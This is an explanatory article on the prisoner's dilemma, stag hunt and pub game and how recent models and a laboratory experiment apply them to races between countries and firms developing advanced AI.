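# Stag hunts, focal points and bargaining in AI cooperation: when refusing a deal is not defection

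## The games and their terms: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and pub game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to ask whether AI companies, the governments that oversee them, and AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision) can cooperate when each has its own interests. For example, two companies might both prefer to develop AI more slowly and safely, but still race because neither expects the other to slow down.

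A common model for such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side has two options, "cooperate" and "defect", so a side that does not cooperate defects. The label "defect" is fine inside the game but misleading when the real situation has a different structure. A company may turn down a proposed agreement because it doubts that the others will keep it, wants a different agreement, or thinks the terms are unfair, and none of these reasons makes the refusal cheating. The stag hunt and the pub game fit some of these cases better.

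### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A player is anyone or anything whose choice affects the result, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives an example with caps. Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, and would rather have either cap than none. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they swap and 1 if they both keep their own caps.

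Payoffs need not be selfish. If Rose cares whether Bill goes bareheaded, her payoffs should reflect that, which may change the game. Many disagreements about which game fits a situation are about what the players care about. The step-by-step reasoning below depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. Their exact sizes start to matter when a player is unsure what the other will do.

A choice is dominant if it is the player's best choice whatever the others do. Bringing an umbrella that weighs nothing is dominant for someone who hates getting wet, since it helps in rain and costs nothing in sunshine. (Strictly this is "weak" dominance, because in sunshine the umbrella makes no difference. A strictly dominant choice is better in every case.)

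An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. When Bill and Rose are each wearing the cap they like less, a swap would be a Pareto improvement. A result is Pareto-optimal when no such improvement is possible. A result can be an equilibrium without being Pareto-optimal, and vice versa.

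### The prisoner's dilemma: temptation

Bill and Rose now each decide whether to give their cap away or keep it, without seeing the other's decision. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters name one player's payoffs in a table like this. R ("reward") is the payoff when both players cooperate, here 2. T ("temptation") is the payoff for not cooperating when the other player does, here 3. P ("punishment") is the payoff when neither cooperates, here 1. S ("sucker") is the payoff for cooperating alone, here 0. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above R, R is above P, and P is above S.

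A cell is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. If both give, Bill can raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping his cap, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one gives, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by keeping. If both keep, a player who switches to giving drops from 1 to 0. So the only equilibrium is for both to keep their caps, although both would prefer the swap.

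Keeping the cap is also strictly dominant, because it gets Bill 3 instead of 2 if Rose gives hers, and 1 instead of 0 if she keeps it. Trust does not help, since Bill would do better to keep his cap even if he were certain that Rose would hand over hers. The obstacle is temptation, so a remedy has to change the payoffs or the rules.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times to see whether people would settle on the equilibrium, and the two players did not. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both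 confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence is the cooperative choice, but each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does.

### The stag hunt: distrust

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of early humans sets out to catch a deer. Each knows that he must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. But if a hare comes within reach of one of them, he chases it, and once he has caught it he cares little that his companions have lost their deer.

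Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he hardly thinks beyond the present moment. Hunters in the modern game have more foresight and face a different problem. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) assigned the payoffs that Rousseau had left unspecified. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

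| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **One hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this stag hunt, R is 4, T and P are both 3, and S is 0. More generally, a stag hunt has R above T, T at least as high as P, and P above S. The important change from the prisoner's dilemma is that R is above T, so nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates.

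Checking each cell of the stag hunt in the same way gives two equilibria. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, one who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. If they do different things, either would gain by matching the other. (The stag hunt and the pub game below each have another equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with particular odds, but it doesn't affect the argument.) Moving from both hunting hare to both hunting stag is a Pareto improvement, and neither hunter would then gain by switching back.

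Two sensible hunters may still fail to make the move. Each wants to hunt stag if the other will, but needs some confidence that the other will. A hunter who thinks the two possibilities equally likely expects an average of 2 from the stag and a sure 3 from the hare, so he hunts hare (which makes hare hunting the "risk-dominant" equilibrium). The obstacle is distrust, and information can remove it, because both will hunt stag if each is convinced that the other will.

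David Hume had described the same structure in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that two men who row a boat together do so by a convention, though they have never promised each other anything. As Skyrms reads the example, each man likes it best when both row and least when he rows alone and wastes his effort. Hume also describes two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can see that if he fails to do his part, the whole project ends. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage this, which makes sense in a stag hunt that requires everyone, because each participant has to trust all the others.

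Small changes in the facts can turn one game into another. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) describes two men in a boat, each with a set of oars, and a hot dinner on the far shore. Either man will row alone if necessary, and will row with the other to get there faster. Cooperation is then dominant, and Skyrms calls the game "Prisoner's Delight". If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, and the game is a stag hunt. In a third version, each man has a set of oars again, but there is no dinner. If speed no longer matters, and the crossing is worth less to each man than the labour of rowing alone, each does best to rest whatever the other does. If both would still prefer sharing the work to staying where they are, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who saw only that the men were idle could not tell which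 game they were in.

### The pub game: disagreement

Unlike players in the stag hunt, players in the pub game disagree about which result is best. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced a game of this kind in 1957 as the "battle of the sexes", about a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet. The version here comes from an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together at a pub, either the Xavier or the Yggdrasil. Alice values an evening at the Xavier twice as much as one at the Yggdrasil, Bob's preference is the reverse, and for both of them company makes an evening at either pub ten times better. Alice's payoff comes first.

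| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

If both are at the Xavier, Alice's payoff would fall from 20 to 1 if she left, and Bob's from 10 to 2 if he did, so this is an equilibrium. Both being at the Yggdrasil is also an equilibrium, with Alice's and Bob's payoffs swapped. If they are in different pubs, either one would gain by joining the other.

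The game again has two equilibria, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Moving from the Xavier to the Yggdrasil gives Bob 10 more and Alice 10 less. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and both are far better than an evening apart.

In the pub game, neither friend is tempted to desert the other, because neither would gain from it. More trust would not be enough to ensure that they meet. Alice and Bob can be entirely honest with each other and still end up in separate pubs, either because each guessed wrongly or because each held out for a favourite. If they meet every week, it can make sense for Alice to hold out, spending a few evenings alone at the Xavier in the hope that Bob will give in for the rest of the year. The payoff of 2 that each gets alone at a favourite pub then works like the no-deal point in bargaining theory, which is the result when the parties reach no agreement.

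### What "defect" means outside the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, to "defect" is to make the choice that gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the cap game, defecting also always leaves the other player worse off. When Bill keeps his cap, Rose gets 0 instead of 2 if she gave hers, and 1 instead of 3 if she kept hers.

Game theorists often use the same word for the stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, but explains that "defection" there is only hunting hare by oneself and that T "is no longer much of a temptation". With the payoffs above, a hare hunter does not gain at his partner's expense. He gets 3 whatever his partner does, and would have got 4 if they had both hunted stag. He does harm a partner who has already gone after the stag and comes home with nothing. But if he announces beforehand that he is going for hare, his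 partner can do the same and get 3. Hunting hare is called defection whether or not he warns his partner, but the two cases deserve different judgements.

In the pub game, the word "defection" has no clear use, because neither pub is the cooperative choice. Going to the Yggdrasil is cooperative if Bob is there and pointless if he isn't. A friend who insists on the Xavier is asking for the outcome that favors her. That may be selfish, but it isn't exploitation, because she gets her 20 only if Bob comes along and gets his 10.

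Some theorists let players in a prisoner's dilemma stay out instead of cooperating or defecting. If either player stays out, both get a payoff between P and R. Suppose a shop down the road will exchange any cap for a fee, which leaves Bill and Rose with 1.5 each if either of them walks away from the swap. If Bill expects Rose to keep her cap, his best reply is now to walk away, since he would get only 1 by keeping his own. Both keeping their caps is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but both walking away is. Defecting now gives a player more than walking away only if the other player cooperates.

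The option to stay out seems to matter in practice. In 1993 experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes found that people who could stay out earned more on average than people who had to play. Those inclined to cooperate did better with the option, and those inclined to defect generally did worse. Orbell and Dawes favoured the explanation that people expect others to behave as they would themselves, so cooperators are more willing to take part.

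### Repetition

The prisoner's dilemma above is played once, but most dealings between people, firms or states are repeated. If Bill and Rose face the same choice every week with new caps, each can base this week's choice on what the other did before.

Skyrms worked through a simple case. Suppose that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Let there be only two strategies. "Always Defect" keeps the cap every time. "Trigger" gives the cap away until the other player keeps theirs, and from then on keeps it for good. With the payoffs of the cap game (Skyrms's own are one point higher throughout, which alters none of the comparisons), the expected totals come out as follows:

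- Two Trigger players get 2 in each of 2.5 rounds, or 5 each.
- Always Defect against Trigger gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 1.5, or 4.5.
- Trigger against Always Defect gets 0 and then 1 in each of the remaining 1.5, or 1.5.
- Two players who always defect get 1 in each of 2.5 rounds, or 2.5 each.

If we treat the repeated game as a single choice between two strategies, the payoffs are R = 5, T = 4.5, P = 2.5 and S = 1.5. R is greater than T, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who cheats once loses more in later rounds than they gain by cheating. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation, and each player has to judge which strategy the other will follow.

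The result depends on the chance of another round. If that chance is below 0.5, future rounds matter too little and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If the players know which round is last, perfectly rational ones would defect in it, because nobody could punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before would then earn them nothing either, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

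### Skyrms's case for the stag hunt

Skyrms gives repetition as one reason to treat the stag hunt as the better model of social cooperation. He finds the argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever he gains by it. Hobbes replies that no society would knowingly accept such a person. In modern terms, the Foole mistakes a repeated prisoner's dilemma for one that is played only once.

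Skyrms's other reason concerns the social contract, the set of rules by which people leave a lawless "state of nature". The state of nature must be an equilibrium, or people would have left it easily. Life under the contract must also be an equilibrium, or it would not last. A stag hunt can represent both conditions, but a single prisoner's dilemma cannot because it has only one equilibrium. The economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore have made the related complaint that if cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the "problem" of reaching it has no solution.

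This is a good argument about arrangements that last, but it is weaker for any particular dispute because it assumes that cooperation, once in place, sustains itself. That assumption may fail when one party can cheat unnoticed or will never meet the others again, and the prisoner's dilemma may then be the right model.

Skyrms stresses that a stag hunt does not guarantee cooperation either. In the models he examined, where successful behaviour spreads through a population, a group of hare hunters keeps hunting hare because a lone stag hunter among them goes hungry. If people occasionally change their behaviour at random, the group will sometimes switch between hare and stag. When these random changes are rare, it spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is hare with the payoffs above.

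Cooperation fared better when Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle let individuals learn whom to deal with. Stag hunters came to hunt with other stag hunters and prospered. When individuals changed partners quickly and strategies slowly, by imitating whoever did best, the hare hunters gradually became stag hunters. When each individual instead chose the best reply to their last partner's behaviour, the group split into two classes that never interacted. These models of small groups with simple habits show that the freedom to choose partners can make cooperation spread, but not how often it does.

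The LessWrong essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* extends this argument. It claims that repeated games usually have many good equilibria, which favour different players (a consequence of the folk theorem). People who have escaped the prisoner's dilemma and learned to trust each other may then face something like the pub game, with several good outcomes available and no agreement on which to pursue.

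The evidence that this happens in "most" cases is thin. One reader of the essay tested the claim on five standard examples of the prisoner's dilemma from Wikipedia. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War nuclear arms race all seemed to fit the pub game better. In sport, an athlete's own choice about doping still looked like a prisoner's dilemma, but the negotiations over who should police doping, and by what rules, seemed closer to the pub game. The reader judged that the prisoner's dilemma remained the more natural model for advertising between rival firms, because each would save money if both advertised less, but there are limits on what competitors may say to each other.

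## When the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt

In the notation above, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in whether T is higher than R, that is, whether a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Opponents of slowing AI development often argue that if one country stops, another will carry on and win. That may be true, but it only means that a country does worse by holding back alone than by racing too (P is higher than S), which is so in both games.

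Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mostly on how the prize for winning compares with the danger of racing. Several recent models show at what point one game becomes the other.

### A prize and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks.

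One of the two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, which is positive because the second country can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is still first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the AI, the misuse of AI to make new weapons, or a war between great powers.

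Counting the baseline pace as cooperation, the expected payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1−x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1−x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5−x)(A−B) − c. The first term, g, is what a country expects to gain from the better chance of coming first. If c is less than g, a country does better by accelerating even if the other holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than g, a country does better by holding back if the other does too, and the game is a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game").

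For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. Then g is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

If the cost is 1, a country that accelerates alone raises its payoff from 6 to 6.6. If the cost is 3, accelerating alone lowers its payoff to 4.6. But at either cost, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by 1.6 if it accelerates too. The difference would still be 1.6 at a cost of 100, because both countries bear the full cost once one accelerates, and the other can still improve its odds by joining in.

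That last result comes from the assumption that a second hasty country adds no further damage, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If it added more than 1.6 to the damage, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

The RAND report also has a repeated version of the game, because AGI is more likely to come after years of investment than after one decision. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until then the countries earn returns on ordinary progress. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. Suppose also, for now, that there are no interim returns and that the cost is 1, which made the single game a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates first gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise it gets an average of 5, because its rival will accelerate too.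 Holding back is worth 6, so it is better as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5%.

Here, as in Skyrms's example, repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if each country notices the other's acceleration before AGI arrives.

The interim returns can make restraint easier or harder to sustain. It becomes easier if a careful country earns more in the meantime, perhaps because it has fewer accidents, and harder if a fast one earns more, which seems more likely where companies compete for customers. Suppose the cost is 3, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and the countries fix their pace in advance. Mutual restraint then stops being an equilibrium if a country that accelerates alone earns only about 0.16 more per round than it would under mutual restraint.

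The RAND report gives the condition under which the AI race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Despite its title, it does not find that the race meets this condition, and it contains no estimates of A, B, x or c.

### How likely disaster has to be

The parameter c combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. A simpler model separates them. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds, it loses control of the AI with probability d, and both sides lose D ("doom"). Otherwise the builder gains W, and the other side loses L because it is at the builder's mercy. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner's AI carries the same risk d.

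A side that builds while the other pauses has an expected payoff of (1−d)W − dD. It is tempted to build only if this is positive, which requires d to be below W/(W+D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

In the middle case, W and L are 1 and D is 9. At a 5% risk of doom, the payoffs (R, T, P, S) are (0, 0.5, −0.45, −1.4), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, they are (0, −1, −1.8, −2.6), which makes it a stag hunt.

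The threshold does not depend on L, the loss from losing the race. A large L is a reason to worry about whether the rival will pause, but not a reason to build against a rival who is certain to. At a 20% risk, raising L from 1 to 9 leaves the game a stag hunt, but it raises the trust threshold (the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is worthwhile) from 44% to 80%. People who stress how bad it would be to come second are therefore describing a problem of trust, though they often present it as a prisoner's dilemma.

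The threshold is easy to calculate from the ratio, but the ratio itself is hard to estimate. Estimates of the risk vary widely, and so do opinions about how bad losing human control would be compared with winning. The model also assumes that nothing is lost by pausing. If a pause means going without medical advances that people badly want, R is below 0 and building is tempting at higher levels of risk.

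### When one side is ahead

So far the two sides have been evenly matched, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Critics of that statement at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is an argument about holding back alone, while the paper is mainly about holding back together.

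In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", so it is worth nothing if the winner takes all. A state that races improves its chances against one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. They chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, which they note are very uncertain. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, its AI will be safe. The danger therefore depends on who wins, unlike in the RAND model, and a state that pauses alone may do some good.

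Four "worlds" are possible, depending on which outcomes are equilibria:

- In **preemption**, both states race.
- In **trust**, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. This is the stag hunt.
- In **safe harmony**, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other.
- In **subversion**, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The table below uses the formulas in the paper's appendix to show how a gap between the states matters in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

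| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | No gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

When the gap is large, the middle of the table is no longer a stag hunt. The frontrunner is so likely to win anyway that it gains little by racing, and once the cost is above about 1.4, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard gains more, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it keeps racing until the cost is above about 3.6. Between these two costs, trust doesn't help, because the laggard would race even if it were sure the frontrunner would pause. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, and it doesn't need to trust the frontrunner, which would pause in any case.

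The two states can also be in different games. With a large gap and a cost of 1, the laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The frontrunner would prefer to pause if the laggard did, but it races because the laggard is going to race. If the frontrunner turned down a pause, it would be because its rival was tempted to race, not because it was tempted itself.

Between evenly matched states, preemption changes to trust at a cost of about 1.6. This threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. Doubling the technological uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because a state has less reason to take risks for a sprint it isn't sure will win.

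### When the case for racing is a case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the people most eager to race hold beliefs that make the game a stag hunt. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

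The first is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state could not control it. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the AI would give its builder a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest.

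Finally, the few people in charge of such an AI would have power over their own country as well as its enemies, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

Even a state that races alone faces these dangers, so the argument does bear on whether T is above R. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence and would build it only if it expected others to. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They infer that verification need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than the alternatives that a state should accept some risk of being cheated.

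The illustration assumes the large gap between R and T that the argument needs, and another example in the same paper is less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of upheaval at home, which would make building less attractive. Still, it shows that a state can be in a stag hunt, prefer mutual restraint, and have good reason to refuse it.

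### When each side can watch the other

Most of these models involve a single decision, but companies can speed up or slow down at any time and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race of this kind. It responds to a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The paper examines whether two firms that care only about profit could do this without government help.

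In the model, knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the fastest the firms can advance their AI. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI stays within what is known to be safe. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, though both gain if they advance together.

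Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under "racing", both firms always develop at full speed. Under "pacing", while the firms are level, they advance only as fast as safety does. A firm that falls behind catches up at full speed. A firm that gets ahead may go some distance beyond what is safe, then stops until safety or its rival catches up.

When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with each other and with safety cannot sustain pacing permanently. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. These cases roughly correspond to the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and safe harmony.

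As a rough illustration, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% a year if they kept pace with safety. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 10% a year, because that risk would outweigh the extra growth. But keeping pace is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by pulling ahead on its own.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, since the firms give up less growth. Patience also helps, because patient firms care more about the future profits that a disaster would destroy. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain an equilibrium, just as hunters in a stag hunt may keep hunting hare. Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it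 is more tempted to race ahead.

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, not because it would harm everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms took some of that harm into account.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma remains the right model for anyone who thinks the danger is small. In the RAND example, this means a shared cost below 1.6. In the model of doom, it means a probability of doom below 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Some optimists may not see a dilemma at all, because if AI is very safe and the losers of the race benefit too, both sides may be better off when both race than when both pause.

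A large prize, like a small risk, can keep the game from being a stag hunt. If the first-mover payoff in the RAND example is 20 instead of 10, g rises from 1.6 to 3.6, and a shared cost of 3 is no longer enough to make the game a stag hunt.

Rivalry over power may be the strongest reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma. A catastrophe that hurts both countries equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so countries that care about those positions will give it less weight. Suppose each country in the RAND example subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. With a shared cost of 3, this changes (R, T, P, S) from (6, 4.6, 3, 1.4), a stag hunt, to (3, 3.9, 1.5, −0.9), a prisoner's dilemma. The shared cost would then have to exceed 4.8 to remove the temptation to defect.

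Katzke and Futerman set this possibility aside by assuming that states seek security, not dominance. That is a fair reply to people who say they want to race only in self-defence, but a weaker one to people who want their side to stay dominant. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei, who later called for pacing, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

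A country's leaders can have different interests from its citizens, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a single player leaves out the "nested games" inside it. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that looks strong now to one that makes the country safer in the long run. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the state, but the person who would hold that power might see it as a benefit. An ageing leader who hopes that AI will extend his life may also value winning much more than his citizens do. If the citizens' first-mover payoff is 10 and their leader's is 20, then at a shared cost of 3 the citizens are in a stag hunt, but the leader, who makes the choice, is in a prisoner's dilemma.

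### Whose beliefs matter

Players act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which makes it easy to identify the game. When the countries disagree, the less worried one largely decides what happens. Suppose one country believes the shared cost is 1 and the other believes it is 3. The first accelerates whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but if it knows what the first believes, it accelerates too. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though the second country has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

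Both countries must be worried, and each must also know that the other is, because a country that wrongly thinks its rival is complacent will expect that rival to accelerate. Evidence about the dangers of AI can change the game, but it helps most when both countries accept it and each can see that the other does.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Twenty-eight countries warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI in the Bletchley Declaration, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. The declaration and the institutes are better evidence than polls about the people who would have to agree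 to a pause. But a government gives up little by signing a declaration, and none of this shows how any government would weigh a catastrophe against winning the race.

Statements from AI companies are also hard to interpret. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support for Amodei's proposal. A company would welcome a general slowdown in a stag hunt because it wants to take part, and in a prisoner's dilemma because it gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it does the same. A company's willingness to let others check that it had slowed down would be a better sign that it wants to take part.

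### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited 471 people through the research recruitment website Prolific, and 340 completed the study. The main analysis covers 338 people with an average age of 28.5. About 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

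Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points (worth £2), and players who tied got 50 each.

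At the end of the race, a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Because a player's unsafe choices put only that player's own earnings at risk, the experiment left out the shared danger that can turn an AI race into a stag hunt in the models above.

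Another reason it can still be a stag hunt is that an unsafe winner risks losing a large prize. Suppose players could choose only between being safe throughout and unsafe throughout, and the race lasted exactly nine rounds. The payoffs would be as follows, alongside the share of unsafe choices people actually made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
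| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

In this simplified race, mutual safety is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is above about 51.5%, and mutual unsafety is an equilibrium if the risk is below about 92.1%. In the coordination zone between these figures, both are equilibria and the game is a stag hunt. The groups at 60% and 90% were in this zone. At 10%, two unsafe players could expect a slightly higher payoff than two safe ones, so the game was not a prisoner's dilemma either.

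Real participants had more options, and some make safety harder to sustain. A player who is unsafe in just one round out of nine beats an opponent who is always safe. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that player's risk is only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a version with four strategies, including two that copy the opponent's last move. When the maximum risk was 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies all began with an unsafe choice. At 90%, the equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the opponent.

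Neither calculation predicts what people did. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected the 90% group to play more safely than the 60% group, but the two behaved almost identically. In the simplified race, a player at 60% needs to be about 68% sure that the opponent will play safely before doing so is worthwhile, while a player at 90% needs to be only 3% sure. If participants had weighed their chances this way, the 90% group should have been far more cautious. The 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, made somewhat more unsafe choices than the others. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, did not predict who would play unsafely.

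The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis, which does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. But the pattern fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent's choice should make no difference to a player who cares only about winning points in that round.

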